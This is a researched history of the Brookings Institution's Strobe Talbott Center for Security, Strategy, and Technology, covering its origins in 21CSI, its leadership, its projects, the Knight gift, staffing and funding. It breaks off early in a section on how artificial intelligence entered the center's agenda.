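# History of the Brookings Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology

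## What is the Talbott Center, and what is it meant to do?

The Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology, or Talbott Center, is the defense and grand-strategy research center of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, D.C. Grand strategy is a country's overall plan for using its armed forces, diplomacy and economy to stay safe and achieve its long-term goals. The center's scholars study US grand strategy, the US military, alliances, nuclear arms control, and the terrorists, militias and criminal groups that American forces encounter abroad. The center is named after Strobe Talbott, a journalist and diplomat who later became president of Brookings and died on 26 November 2026, according to Brookings' *Reflecting on Strobe Talbott* (2026).

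### Brookings and its Foreign Policy program

Brookings dates from 1916. Its original purpose was to help the government solve problems through rigorous research, according to its current president, Cecilia Rouse, in Brookings' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). It is a nonprofit and calls itself nonpartisan. It had 49 trustees and employed 603 people during 2024, according to Brookings' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026). The trustees are responsible for the institution and Rouse reports to them, but under Brookings' *Research independence and integrity policies* each scholar has final say over the methods and conclusions of his or her own work. A report from the Talbott Center therefore gives the views of the people who wrote it, and the center itself takes no official positions.

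Brookings has five research programs: Economic Studies, Global Economy and Development, Foreign Policy, Governance Studies, and Brookings Metro, which works on cities and regions. Foreign Policy has the third-highest spending. It accounted for $15.4 million of the $105.2 million Brookings spent in the year to June 2025, according to Brookings' *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants* (2025). About three quarters of the program's spending went to salaries and benefits. At the end of the year, Brookings also held $21.6 million that donors had restricted to foreign policy work, not counting permanent endowment.

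Brookings describes the program's specialty as long research that looks past the day's events and "quiet counsel" to senior officials. It says its scholars helped design the United Nations and the Marshall Plan and developed early doctrine for the nuclear age. These are large claims that Brookings makes about itself, but they show that the program wants to reach the people who run American foreign policy. Brookings also says its scholars have served in the National Security Council, the State Department or the Defense Department under every president since Franklin Roosevelt.

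Brookings' *Centers, projects, and initiatives* lists five centers in the program. Four are regional, covering Asia, China, the Middle East, and Europe and its ties to the United States. The Talbott Center is the only one that focuses on a subject rather than a region, so it tends to handle general questions about military force. Its scholars also work with the regional centers on issues such as China's changing strategy and provocations by North Korea and Iran.

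A center at Brookings is a group of scholars under a director, with its own projects and sometimes its own donors. Michael O'Hanlon, the Talbott Center's director, holds the Philip H. Knight Chair in Defense and Strategy. He is also director of research for the whole Foreign Policy program, and Brookings lists him as co-director of one of the center's projects, so the center is not sharply separate from the program.

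The Talbott Center is legally part of Brookings. An American charity must name the organizations it controls in its annual tax return, and Brookings' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* lists none of its research centers. It names only a dormant company in New Delhi and a Washington shell that exists to hold a single share in that company. The center's money is therefore Brookings' money, and because the audited accounts break spending down no further than the program level, outsiders cannot use them to find out what the center costs.

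### The mandate and its three themes

Brookings groups the center's work under American leadership, national security, and transnational threats.

The theme of American leadership covers grand strategy, alliances and multilateral institutions. Scholars ask whether the strategy the United States has followed since the Second World War still suits it. The reasons Brookings gives for asking now are "actual and perceived" failures of US policy in the Middle East, China's rise and more aggressive conduct, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and new technologies that have helped hostile states and cross-border groups. The wording slightly favors American leadership, which is in the theme's title, while calls for the country to pull back are described as a development whose consequences urgently need study. But Brookings does present the choice of strategy as an open debate.

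Military aid to partner countries is part of this theme. The center scheduled a discussion of it for 20 July 2026 with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat and the ranking member of the House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on Africa. The announcement, Brookings' *The future of security assistance* (2026), contrasted the US failure to build effective local forces in Afghanistan and Mali with aid to Ukraine, which has served central American goals. Jacobs was to discuss how Washington could get a better return on such aid, especially in regions like Africa to which the Trump administration gives lower priority. The center's chosen moderators were Dafna Rand, a former director of foreign assistance at the State Department, and Alexander Noyes, co-author of *War at Arm's Length*, a work on building partner forces.

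National security is the theme closest to the Pentagon's work. It covers what Brookings calls "hard power" questions: military readiness, defense budgets, war planning, the modernization of the armed forces, and the deterrence of Russia and China. It also covers nuclear doctrine, arms control, and rivalry in outer space and cyberspace. Brookings lists "US policy in a changing nuclear landscape", an event held at Brookings on 27 February 2026, among the main events of the center's arms control project.

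Defense industry belongs to the same theme, and a longer piece of work gives a better idea of the style of argument. Brookings' *Building greater resilience and capacity in the US national security industrial base* (2025), a report of 26 November 2025, starts from the complaint that nearly every industry now wants the label "national security". Its authors accept that the label should reach beyond arms makers to some civilian supply chains. They would apply it only where three conditions hold together:

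- An adversary could cut the supply, and the cut would quickly endanger lives, national defense or an essential part of the economy.
- No substitute exists, or nobody could bring one into use quickly.
- Neither allies nor domestic investment could add capacity in time.

The paper then goes through the 16 sectors that the Department of Homeland Security counts as critical infrastructure, except for the defense industry, to see where such weak points may lie. It leaves out natural disasters, mostly leaves out cyberattacks, and does not ask the country to make everything for itself. The Uniformed Services University, a military medical school, paid for part of the project, with the usual notice that the conclusions are not the government's. Work in the center's field can thus be funded by the Defense Department, which the field studies. Brookings addresses the worry that such funding could influence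 the findings with this notice and its rule on scholars' independence.

The center studies transnational threats because, despite the talk of great powers, many American troops spend their time fighting terrorists, rebels and criminals. It focuses mainly on the wider Middle East, but also covers Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. Vanda Felbab-Brown, a senior fellow at the center, writes much of its work on these threats. On 24 June 2026 she published "The spiking threat", about the spread of Mexican cartels to Europe, Canada, Africa, the Asia-Pacific and the rest of Latin America. Brookings also lists a May 2026 online event on Mexico's government and its relations with the United States.

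### Publications, meetings and visiting officers

The center's scholars write policy briefs, reports, books and opinion pieces, and comment in the press. They sometimes gather papers into a series. "The Talbott Papers on Implications of Russia's Invasion of Ukraine", which Brookings dates to 2024, is the one named after Strobe Talbott. The center has worked with the Center on the United States and Europe on papers about the war.

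Meetings matter about as much. The center invites senior people from the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence agencies and international organizations to speak in public, and its projects hold smaller gatherings. Each year it also hosts a group of Federal Executive Fellows, serving officers from the US military and other security agencies who spend the year at Brookings. The fellowships may be more useful than the public events, because they give future commanders much more time around the scholars than officials get at an event lasting an hour or two, but Brookings offers no measure of what either achieves.

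### The standing projects

Brookings names five standing projects in the center's own description, but only two of them in its description of the Foreign Policy program. It gives a third version in the program's list of centers and projects. The dates of recent work help show which projects are still active.

| Project | Program's description | Program's project list | Recent dated work |
|---|---|---|---|
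| Africa Security Initiative | Named | Current | Event, 2 June 2026 |
| Initiative on Nonstate Armed Actors | Named | Current | Article, 30 September 2026 |
| Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Initiative | Not named | Current | Article, 7 October 2026 |
| Defense Industrial Base Working Group | Not named | Absent | Article, 26 October 2015 |
| Project on International Order and Strategy | Not named | Archived | – |

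Three projects are active. The Africa Security Initiative covers military, social and human security on the continent. O'Hanlon and Felbab-Brown direct it together, but its participants also come from outside the center and include economists from another Brookings program, US officials and university scholars, according to Brookings' *Africa Security Initiative*. Its featured event in June 2026 was about *War at Arm's Length*, which was also the basis for the discussion with Jacobs a few weeks later.

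Felbab-Brown leads the Initiative on Nonstate Armed Actors by herself. It studies militants, militias and criminal groups that gain power at the expense of governments. Brookings' *About the initiative* argues that such groups are more than a policing problem, because growing numbers of people rely on them for basic security and on illegal trades for a living. Some governments fight these groups, while others come to terms with them.

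The Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Initiative follows nuclear negotiations between the United States and Russia and the spread of nuclear weapons elsewhere. Its absence from the program's description looks like an oversight, because the initiative is active. Brookings' *Research and commentary* list for arms control has two articles by Steven Pifer from the autumn of 2026, the later one on Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats. It also has two from the spring that O'Hanlon wrote or co-wrote, on Iran and on nuclear arithmetic among three powers. Yet Brookings lists only three experts for the initiative, names none of them as director, and leaves Pifer out.

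The Defense Industrial Base Working Group appears to be dormant. It brought together people from industry, universities, the press, Congress and the executive branch to discuss the future of the companies that supply the armed forces, and it produced a white paper on the main questions. Brookings' *About the National Security Industrial Base* still says that the Talbott Center formed the group and that it has met "over the last two years". But the text is outdated, because it lists Ash Carter, one of the group's guests, as deputy defense secretary, a post he left in 2013. The newest article in Brookings' *National Security Industrial Base* collection is from October 2015. The group may still meet in private, but there is no public evidence that it does.

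The group is also older than its web pages suggest. Brookings' *The health and financial standing of the defense industry* shows its members already meeting while Robert Gates ran the Pentagon and Carter was an under secretary, sometime between 2009 and 2011. Yet the agenda for that meeting gives O'Hanlon his present title, director of the Strobe Talbott Center. Old Brookings pages evidently display current names and titles, so the center's present name on a page doesn't show that the center had that name when the work appeared.

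Brookings has archived the fifth project, on International Order and Strategy, although the center still describes the project as hosting regular events. The industrial group is quiet, and the three remaining projects deal with nuclear arms, Africa and armed groups. The center continues to work on grand strategy and the defense industry, but through individual reports, events and scholars rather than an active standing project.

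### Where technology stands in the mandate

Technology has a modest place in the center's mandate, despite being in its name. Brookings' *Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology* opens with a one-sentence statement of purpose that covers grand strategy, foreign policy, military affairs, transnational threats and arms control, but not technology. The next sentence mentions technology as a part of military affairs, alongside defense modernization and innovation.

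The fuller description also places technology under the national security theme, alongside defense policy and strategic weapons. Scholars working on that theme ask how new technologies in military operations will change the rivalry among the great powers and how that rivalry will shape the technologies. They also ask what technical change means for nuclear doctrine and arms control. Under the American leadership theme, technology appears only as one of the things that have made the world harder for Washington to manage. In practice, research on technology also extends beyond national security. In April 2026, for example, Felbab-Brown and Diana Paz García published an article on how technology is changing crime and terrorism, which falls under transnational threats.

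Artificial intelligence is neither one of the center's themes nor a topic within one. The center's description uses the term once, in the name of the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative (AIET), a separate Brookings body with which the center often works. Brookings counts AIET among the research efforts that its executive office runs or that cut across programs, so it is outside the Foreign Policy program.

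## Where did the center come from?

The Talbott Center grew out of the Center for 21st Century Security and Intelligence (21CSI), which Brookings launched on 12 March 2013 with cybersecurity as one of its four parts. Its founding director was Peter W. Singer, author of *Wired for War*, a 2009 bestseller about military robots. Singer had already founded and run two Brookings projects, one on US relations with the Islamic world and one called the 21st Century Defense Initiative.

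### The four parts of 21CSI

Michael O'Hanlon, who was already director of research for the Foreign Policy program, led the defense policy team. Its members included Vanda Felbab-Brown, the South Asian security specialist Stephen Cohen, and the Federal Executive Fellows. Steven Pifer, a former special assistant to the president, led the Arms Control Initiative, which covered nuclear and conventional disarmament and the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programs. The initiative was also meant to train younger scholars. Robert Einhorn, then the State Department's adviser on nonproliferation, planned to join it that spring.

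The Brookings Institution's launch release, *Brookings Launches the Center for 21st Century Security and Intelligence (21CSI)* (2013), presented the intelligence and cybersecurity projects as new. Bruce Riedel, who had spent 30 years in the intelligence community, led the Intelligence Project, which studied how intelligence and policymaking affect each other. He worked with Paul Pillar, John McLaughlin, and officers on loan from the intelligence agencies, and had an advisory group of former senior officials. Brookings called it the first such project at a major research institution.

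The cybersecurity project relied on people with looser ties to Brookings. Its main figure, Ian Wallace, was a visiting fellow and former British defense official who had helped develop Britain's cyber strategy. The rest of the team were nonresident fellows, whose main work was elsewhere. They included Noah Shachtman, an editor at *Wired*, and Ralph Langner, known for working out what the Stuxnet computer worm did.

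Strobe Talbott, then president of Brookings, said 21CSI would put Brookings "at the forefront of research and public debate" on security. The center would bring together existing Brookings scholars and new experts in fields such as cyber and intelligence policy. Martin Indyk, who ran the Foreign Policy program, described it as a response to enormous changes in global security. Neither named a particular threat. The more specific argument for the center was that defense, cybersecurity, arms control and intelligence overlap, so scholars should study them together.

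Later in 2013, John R. Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan, joined the center. The Brookings Institution's *General John Allen (USMC Ret.), former ISAF commander, joins Brookings* described 21CSI as a hub for security work with the regional centers, especially the one on the Middle East. Allen had already written a report on Afghanistan with O'Hanlon and Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense.

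The center's work under Singer included a symposium on 12 March 2014, exactly a year after the launch. The Brookings Institution's *Securing America's Future in the New "Interwar Years"* (2014) records that military officers presented their own research there, including papers on undersea drones and on how the Department of Homeland Security buys unmanned aircraft. The head of Army Cyber Command gave the keynote address. Singer compared the moment to the 1920s and 1930s, when officers with little money worked out how to use aircraft carriers and land troops from the sea.

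David Kilcullen, a former counterinsurgency adviser to the US government, gave the opening talk, which focused more on irregular warfare than on new machines. He said that about 83% of conflicts since 1815 had involved at least one non-state armed group, and that the United States had entered a large irregular war every 20 to 25 years since the 1840s. He expected another within a decade or two. The symposium was the fifth in an annual series that predated 21CSI.

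### Who led it after Singer

Singer left in 2014 and moved to New America, another Washington think tank. He was still director at the March symposium. CableLabs' *P.W. Singer* (2014), a speaker's biography posted in June, also calls him director, but this is weak evidence that he stayed until summer, because event organizers often reuse old biographies. By 2 October, the Brookings Institution (2014) listed O'Hanlon as co-director.

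It is unclear who O'Hanlon's first co-director was. The Brookings Institution (2015) again listed O'Hanlon as co-director in March 2015. Allen seems unlikely to have shared the role then, because he was the president's special envoy to the coalition against the Islamic State from September 2014 until about November 2015. Lawfare's *John R. Allen* places his co-directorship after his time as envoy.

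Allen was co-director when 21CSI hosted John Brennan, the director of the CIA, for a talk on threats to the United States. The Brookings Institution's *Watch CIA Director Brennan on emerging challenges for the US* is undated, but the talk must have taken place before Brennan left the CIA in January 2017. Allen was still co-director on 24 January 2017, according to TPS's photo caption *John Allen, Co-Director, Center for 21stCentury Security and Intelligence, The Brookings Institution* (2017).

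Allen's title had changed by August 2017, when the Brookings Institution's *Center for 21st Century Security and Intelligence*, an archived web page, listed him as "Chair, Security and Strategy" and Riedel as director of the Intelligence Project. Brookings never made clear whether the chair was a new name for the co-directorship or a separate post. Allen did not keep it long, as the Brookings Institution (2017) named him its next president on 4 October and he succeeded Talbott on 6 November.

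No director of 21CSI is known for almost three years after that. The February 2019 résumé of O'Hanlon, the obvious person to run it, lists him as senior fellow, director of research and holder of an endowed chair, but not as head of any center (the Brookings Institution's *Michael E. O'Hanlon*, 2019). A booklet for donors from November 2019, the Brookings Institution's *About Brookings and Foreign Policy* (2019), also mentions no such post, although it names the directors of the centers on China, East Asia, the Middle East and Europe. The foreign policy pages of the Brookings Institution's *2019 Annual Report* (2019) do not mention 21CSI, though this alone would prove little because annual reports are selective. Together, these documents suggest that 21CSI had become more of a label for a few scholars than a working center.

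### What became of the intelligence and cybersecurity projects

Only the two projects that Brookings had called new in 2013 did not last. Wallace spent two years at Brookings and then became co-director of New America's Cybersecurity Initiative, according to the Brookings Institution's *Ian Wallace*. He was at Brookings by March 2013, so he had probably left by spring 2015. His project thus lost its main scholar at about the same time as 21CSI lost Singer, who had published a book on cybersecurity with Allan Friedman in January 2014.

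Brookings does not appear to have announced the project's end. Interest in cybersecurity continued, and the archived page from August 2017 features an article on foreign cyber interference in American elections. But none of the Talbott Center's standing projects today is about cybersecurity.

The Intelligence Project lasted longer but seems to have moved out of 21CSI. In September 2015 a speaker introduced Riedel as a member of both 21CSI and the Center for Middle East Policy (Brookings Institution, 2015), and he still belonged to both in August 2017. The November 2019 donors' booklet still lists him as director of the Intelligence Project, but gives the Center for Middle East Policy as his only center. Brookings may have shortened his entry, but more likely the project moved with him, which would have left 21CSI without an intelligence project despite having "Intelligence" in its name.

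### How "Technology" entered the name

Before Brookings adopted the name "Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology", it used the label "Security and Strategy". Allen's chair had that label in 2017, as did the post held by Frank Rose, a former assistant secretary of state for arms control.

The years 2018 to 2021, often given for Rose's time as the center's co-director, are roughly the dates of his whole time at Brookings. He worked at the Aerospace Corporation, a research center for military space programs, in 2017 and 2018. The Department of Energy later published a biography that mentions his co-directorship just before his dates at Aerospace, so a reader could easily assume that he went directly from Aerospace to the co-directorship.

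Notices from the time show that Rose became co-director later, probably in the summer of 2020. The Mid-Coast Forum's *Frank A. Rose* (2020), which advertised a talk on 10 February, gives his title as senior fellow for security and strategy. He was still only a senior fellow on 26 May, when he joined a panel for the Brookings Institution's *The Future of High-Tech Warfare* (2020). On 15 September, he and O'Hanlon both appeared as "Co-Director, Security and Strategy" in the Brookings Institution's *Defense Policy and the 2020 Election* (2020).

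The September transcript also places Rose in the Center for 21st Century Security and Intelligence, the latest known dated use of that name. The earliest known use of the new name came seven months later. On 22 April 2021, President Biden announced that he would nominate Rose as second-in-command of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads. The next day, *President Biden Sends Hruby's NNSA Nomination to the Senate* (2021), in the trade newsletter Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor, called him co-director of the Center for Security, Strategy and Technology. The AIP, a physics organization that reports on science policy, used the same title for him within days.

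The name therefore changed between 15 September 2020 and 23 April 2021. This range is approximate because Brookings staff were slow to update titles. The Brookings Institution's podcast *The Art of War in an Age of Peace* (4 June 2021) gave O'Hanlon's title as co-director of the Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology, but a webinar on the same book eleven days later used the old title, co-director of "Security and Strategy". An old title therefore doesn't prove that the new name did not yet exist, though a new title does show that the name was in use by that date.

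Brookings is not known to have announced or explained the change. In 2013 it issued a news release with statements from its president and the head of the program, but this time the new name seems to have just appeared in people's titles.

The co-directors' work suggests a reason. At the September 2020 event, Rose argued that Russia and China had largely closed the gap with American conventional forces in Eastern Europe and the western Pacific. He said the winner of the November presidential election would have to renew America's conventional forces, modernize its nuclear arsenal and invest in new technologies such as hypersonic weapons, and that this would be hard even with a budget of about $740 billion a year. Six years earlier, by contrast, Kilcullen had emphasized irregular wars.

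O'Hanlon, meanwhile, was finishing his first book to recommend an overall foreign policy for the United States. The book, published in May 2021, argued for firmly defending existing allies and open sea lanes but against bringing Ukraine or Georgia into NATO. He added pandemics, digital threats and climate change to the Pentagon's usual list of dangers. "Strategy" and "Technology" described the two men's work better than "Intelligence" did. That may be why Brookings chose those words, but this is only a guess.

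### Is 21CSI really the predecessor?

21CSI was the predecessor of the Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology, but the later center is not the same organization under a new name. The clearest continuity is in the people. Rose went from 21CSI to co-director of the renamed center without changing jobs. Felbab-Brown belonged to 21CSI at its launch and still did in November 2019, and the Brookings Institution's *Experts* now lists her among the Talbott Center's scholars. It also lists the Federal Executive Fellows, who were part of the defense policy team in 2013.

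O'Hanlon's biography also appears on two other organizations' websites. Coursalytics' *Michael O'Hanlon* lists him as a member of 21CSI and co-leader of the Africa Security Initiative, the working group on the defense industry, and a "Security and Strategy team". Policy Forum's *Michael O'Hanlon* lists the same three leadership posts, but with the Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology in place of the team. The simplest reading is that Brookings turned the team into the center, although neither copy is dated.

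Continuity was more mixed among the projects. Defense policy and arms control continued, while intelligence and cybersecurity dropped out. The later center also added subjects outside 21CSI's four parts, notably grand strategy and alliances. In October 2014, Brookings listed the scholars of the Project on International Order and Strategy separately from 21CSI. The Talbott Center now counts that project as one of its own, although Brookings has archived it. The 2019 booklet listed Robert Kagan, a historian of American foreign policy, and Jeffrey Feltman, a former UN official, without a center, and both are now on the Talbott Center's list.

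The web address of the Talbott Center's page at Brookings contains the words "center for security strategy and technology", which links the center's current name to its previous one. There is no similar link to 21CSI, so the case for calling 21CSI the predecessor depends on the people and the projects.

The Senate confirmed Rose on 29 July 2021, and he took up his post at the National Nuclear Security Administration on 2 August, leaving O'Hanlon in charge of the center. The table lists the center's leaders up to that point.

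| Name in use | Dates | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| 21CSI | March 2013 to mid-2014 | Singer |
| 21CSI | By October 2014 to late 2015 | O'Hanlon and an unknown co-director |
| 21CSI | About late 2015 to 2017 | Allen and probably O'Hanlon |
| 21CSI | November 2017 to mid-2020 | Unknown |
| 21CSI, alongside "Security and Strategy" | By September 2020 | O'Hanlon and Rose |
| Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology | By April 2021 to August 2021 | O'Hanlon and Rose |

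## When and why was it named for Strobe Talbott, and who has run it since?

Brookings almost certainly named the center after Strobe Talbott in 2021, about five years before he died, as part of a $15 million gift from one of its trustees, Phil Knight. The often-given date of 2023 is too late. Michael O'Hanlon has directed the center the whole time.

### The Knight gift

Knight co-founded Nike. He and his wife, Penny, made the largest charitable donation of 2025, $2 billion to a medical university in Oregon, according to *Phil and Penny Knight’s donation to OHSU* (Di Mento, 2025). His $15 million gift to Brookings was much smaller but large for a think tank, and almost as much as the entire Foreign Policy program spent in the year to June 2025. Brookings said the gift was the largest commitment an individual donor had ever made to one of its research programs.

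Part of the money endowed the Philip H. Knight Chair in Defense and Strategy. Brookings invests an endowment and spends the returns, so this one can fund a scholar's post indefinitely. The rest of the money was to support the center for five years. Brookings did not announce how it would divide the money.

Knight said it was "essential that we get great-power relations right" and that he wanted to support research for a more cooperative and secure world. John R. Allen, then president of Brookings, thanked him for his generosity to the foreign policy scholars, and neither of them mentioned technology.

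### When the name changed

The announcement is undated, and the only dates on its web page are for unrelated events in July 2026. But the announcement quotes Allen as president, and he resigned in June 2022, so Brookings must have announced the gift before he left.

O'Hanlon's job titles narrow the range. On 4 June 2021, Brookings still used the center's old name, and O'Hanlon held a different endowed post, the Sydney Stein, Jr. Chair. An undated speaker's biography from Stand Together, a philanthropic network, also uses the old name, but it says O'Hanlon directs the center and "will be the inaugural holder" of the Knight Chair. He shared the directorship with Frank Rose until Rose left at the start of August 2021, so the biography was probably written after that.

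The earliest known use of the new name is in O'Hanlon's Brookings résumé (2021), which lists him as director of the Strobe Talbott Center and holder of the Knight Chair. Its file name is dated 12 October 2021. The date alone is weak evidence, because Brookings could have saved a newer résumé under an old file name, but the contents fit it. The newest books listed are from 2021, and the résumé omits a Pentagon advisory board that O'Hanlon joined that year. The new name therefore probably came into use between August and mid-October 2021, with the announcement at about the same time or a little earlier.

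Brookings' donor lists are consistent with this but are not enough on their own to establish the date. For July to December 2021, Brookings listed only Knight in its top band, for gifts of $2 million or more. But he was also in the top band for the second half of 2022 (Brookings, 2023) and the second half of 2023 (Brookings, 2024). Someone who saw only the last list could easily think the gift was new in 2023.

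The new name was certainly in use by 2 October 2023, but the center was not renamed that year. Even setting aside the résumé, the gift and the decision to rename the center must have come before Allen resigned in 2022.

### Why Talbott?

Talbott came from Dayton, Ohio, and studied at Yale and then Oxford, where he lived with Bill Clinton. While he was there, *Time* magazine asked him to help translate the leaked memoirs of Nikita Khrushchev, the former Soviet leader. This led to a job at *Time*, where he spent 21 years, writing mainly about US-Soviet relations, according to ABC News' *Strobe Talbott, former Time magazine reporter and deputy secretary of state* (2026).

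Clinton brought Talbott into government after winning the presidency. According to the obituary, Talbott joined the State Department in 1994, but his Brookings résumé (2019) lists him there from 1993, as ambassador at large for the former Soviet states. As deputy secretary of state from 1994 to 2001, he designed the administration's policy toward Russia and negotiated with India after its 1998 nuclear tests. He spent a year at Yale before running Brookings from 2002 to 2017, then stayed on as a distinguished fellow.

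Brookings said the new name recognized Talbott's "remarkable contributions" to the institution and to American foreign policy, and Brookings' *About Foreign Policy* still gives that reason. That tribute would have suited any of the program's centers, but Talbott's work on Russia and nuclear diplomacy fits this center's interest in strategy and arms control, and he was president of Brookings when its predecessor, 21CSI, opened. His career had much less to do with technology. The arrangement also honored Knight, whose name went on the chair.

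Talbott died at 80 at his home in East Hampton, New York, after a long illness. Brookings credited him with "an enduring legacy at Brookings and beyond" and published tributes from its scholars. They shared personal memories and discussed his influence on American foreign policy, Europe and Brookings, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The center had been named in his honor about five years earlier.

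### O'Hanlon's directorship

O'Hanlon has worked at Brookings since October 1994. His first two degrees were in the physical sciences and engineering, and he taught physics in French as a Peace Corps volunteer in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. He then earned a doctorate in public and international affairs at Princeton and spent five years at the Congressional Budget Office, where he worked on nuclear weapons and defense spending.

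He was still the center's director in August 2026, according to a résumé published by Brookings. He also directs research for the whole program, which gives the center strong influence there but makes it depend heavily on one scholar with other work.

O'Hanlon has also advised parts of the government that the center studies. He sat on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon, from 2021 to 2025, and on a CIA advisory board in 2011 and 2012. His Brookings biography lists both posts, along with a consultancy for Forum AI that ended by April 2026. Such posts can help a scholar understand how officials think but also make it harder to criticize those officials, so it helps that readers can find out about the posts.

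### Who works there

In January 2026, Brookings listed 19 experts at the center. The table lists scholars as resident unless Brookings calls them nonresident.

| Category | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Resident scholars | 5 | Felbab-Brown, Feltman, Gordon, Kagan, O'Hanlon |
| Nonresident senior fellows | 9 | Creedon, Kahl, Kreps, Piccone, Robinson, Saunders, Stefanick, Talmadge, Zvobgo |
| Nonresident fellows | 3 | Kerr, Rutenbar, Sankaran |
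| Federal Executive Fellows | 2 | Garvin, Sato |

Almost two thirds of the experts therefore had their main jobs elsewhere. The center's four staff were a director of operations and three senior research assistants. Including them, it had only nine regular scholars and staff in Washington. One of the two Federal Executive Fellows, Tomohiro Sato, was a colonel in Japan's air force, so the fellowships are not limited to Americans.

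Brookings gives the experts' current titles but not their past jobs. At least seven of them, however, had held senior posts in the US government or armed forces:

- **Colin Kahl** served in the Obama administration and was under secretary of defense for policy under Biden.
- **Philip Gordon** worked for Clinton and Obama and was Vice President Kamala Harris's national security adviser.
- **Jeffrey Feltman**, a career diplomat, was an assistant secretary of state under Obama and a special envoy under Biden.
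- **Madelyn Creedon** worked on nuclear and defense policy under Obama.
- **Ted Piccone** was a foreign policy official under Clinton.
- **Robert Kagan** worked in the State Department under Reagan.
- **Lori Robinson**, a retired Air Force general, led US Northern Command under Obama and then Trump.

Most of the civilians therefore served Democratic presidents, and none is known to have held a political post under Trump.

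The best-known arrivals since the renaming strengthened this tilt. Kahl joined in 2023, after leaving the Pentagon. Mara Karlin, who had been an assistant secretary of defense under Biden, followed in 2024. Gordon and Thomas Wright came after the administration ended in January 2025. Wright had worked on Biden's National Security Council staff and, before that, at Brookings. Former officials often go to think tanks, and some later return to government. The center gains people who know how decisions get made, but they may also have to judge policies they helped write.

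Neither Karlin nor Wright was on the center's list in January 2026, though both may still have been at Brookings. Karlin was still publishing there in late 2026, when she and Jonathan Panikoff wrote about their meetings with Israeli, Palestinian and American officials, according to Newsroom America.

Gordon's title, Sydney Stein, Jr. Scholar, resembles that of the chair O'Hanlon held before the Knight gift. If the same endowment funds both positions, the gift freed that money for another scholar as well as giving the center's director a new chair. Brookings has not confirmed that the endowment is the same.

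### What the money means for independence

Knight was a trustee when he made the gift, so he had a formal role in governing the institution whose research he was funding. He also had a business interest in the center's work on U.S. policy toward China, because Nike makes and sells a great deal there. There is no public evidence that he tried to influence the center's findings.

The endowed chair is the safer part of the gift, because a donor who has already paid for an endowment can't easily threaten to stop paying, and Brookings' rules give each scholar the final say over his or her conclusions. The five-year support is riskier, since the center may want the donor to renew it and could avoid work that would annoy him. The rule about conclusions doesn't fully prevent this, because scholars can also be cautious in choosing what to study.

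Brookings also takes money from arms makers and military bodies. These are some of the donors for July 2024 to June 2025 in Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026):

| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Northrop Grumman | $250,000–$499,999 |
| Bell Textron | $50,000–$99,999 |
| Lockheed Martin | $25,000–$49,999 |
| US Air Force, US Coast Guard, Army War College, Marine Corps University, Japan Air Self-Defense Force | $25,000–$49,999 each |
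| HII (a builder of warships), Mitsubishi Heavy Industries America | $10,000–$24,999 each |

The five companies gave between $345,000 and $700,000 in total, less than 1% of what Brookings spent that year. If all of it went to the Foreign Policy program, it would still be less than 5% of the program's spending. But even a small share could matter to a small center that writes about defense budgets and the arms industry. Brookings does not list how much each center received.

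The US and Japanese air forces may be donating to pay for their officers' places at the center. Each had a colonel there in January 2026, and both were in the same donation band the year before, but Brookings does not give the purpose of the donations.

Brookings does not let companies, corporate foundations or governments, whether American or foreign, give anonymously. It considers other requests for anonymity case by case, and reviews anonymous gifts under the same policies as other gifts. Outsiders can therefore see which arms makers and governments give money, but they can't identify every large donor. The donor list for the year to June 2025 has an anonymous donor in the top band, who must be a private individual or a noncorporate organization.

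According to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Brookings Institution*, Brookings' funding from foreign governments and corporations came under public scrutiny during Talbott's presidency. Foreign governments were still donating in the year to June 2025, when Sweden's foreign ministry gave at least $500,000, and Norway's foreign ministry and Taiwan's representative office in Washington each gave at least $250,000. All three governments have a strong interest in American security policy.

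Other critics focus on the politics of the staff. InfluenceWatch's *Brookings Institution*, a critical profile, reports that people who named Brookings as their employer gave over $154,000 to Democrats in the 2016 election cycle and nothing to Republicans. By August of the 2020 cycle, they had given $113,000 to Democrats and $45 to Republicans. The figures cover all of Brookings and predate the Knight gift, so they can't show bias in the center's research, but they match the backgrounds of the center's former officials. A center with few people from Republican administrations may miss arguments they would make.

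### Have the five years ended?

If Brookings counted the five years of support from the announcement, they should have ended in 2026 or should end soon. Brookings is not known to have announced an end or a renewal.

Knight's payments continued for most of that time. He was in the top band in each of five successive budget years, most recently for July to December 2025, according to Brookings (2026). That totals at least $10 million, which would fit a $15 million gift paid in installments. But the lists do not give the purpose of the payments, so some of the money may have been for something else or part of a new gift. The Knight Chair's endowment will keep it going, but the center may need new money for the rest of its work.

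## How did artificial intelligence enter its agenda?

Artificial intelligence (AI) entered the center's work in 2017 and 2018, when two of its scholars wrote about military robots and the future of war. In 2019, Brookings began unofficial talks with Chinese experts on AI and national security. Colin Kahl, who joined the center in 2023, went on to lead the American side and has written several essays on AI competition with China. AI is still a minor subject for the center.

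### From robots to "hyperwar"

21CSI's early interests in cybersecurity and military robots were related to AI but distinct from it. Cybersecurity is about protecting one's own computers and attacking an enemy's, and people flew most military drones of the time by remote control.

The earliest known work on AI by one of 21CSI's leaders is "On Hyperwar", an article that John R. Allen wrote with the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain. It appeared in the naval affairs magazine *Proceedings* in July 2017. "Hyperwar" is their name for very fast, intense combat in which machines share information and strike where defenses are weakest.

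Allen became president of Brookings that November and brought his interest in AI to the job. Brookings founded its AI initiative, AIET, the next year. In 2020 Allen and Darrell West, a Brookings scholar who studies technology policy, published *Turning Point*, a general book on AI policy. Much of Brookings' early work on AI therefore developed outside the defense center, although Allen had come from there.

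### O'Hanlon's forecasts

Michael O'Hanlon came to AI through a long-running attempt to predict which technologies would transform war. In a book published in 2000, he sorted military technology into 29 categories, none of them devoted to AI, and predicted that only computer hardware and software would undergo revolutionary change by 2020.

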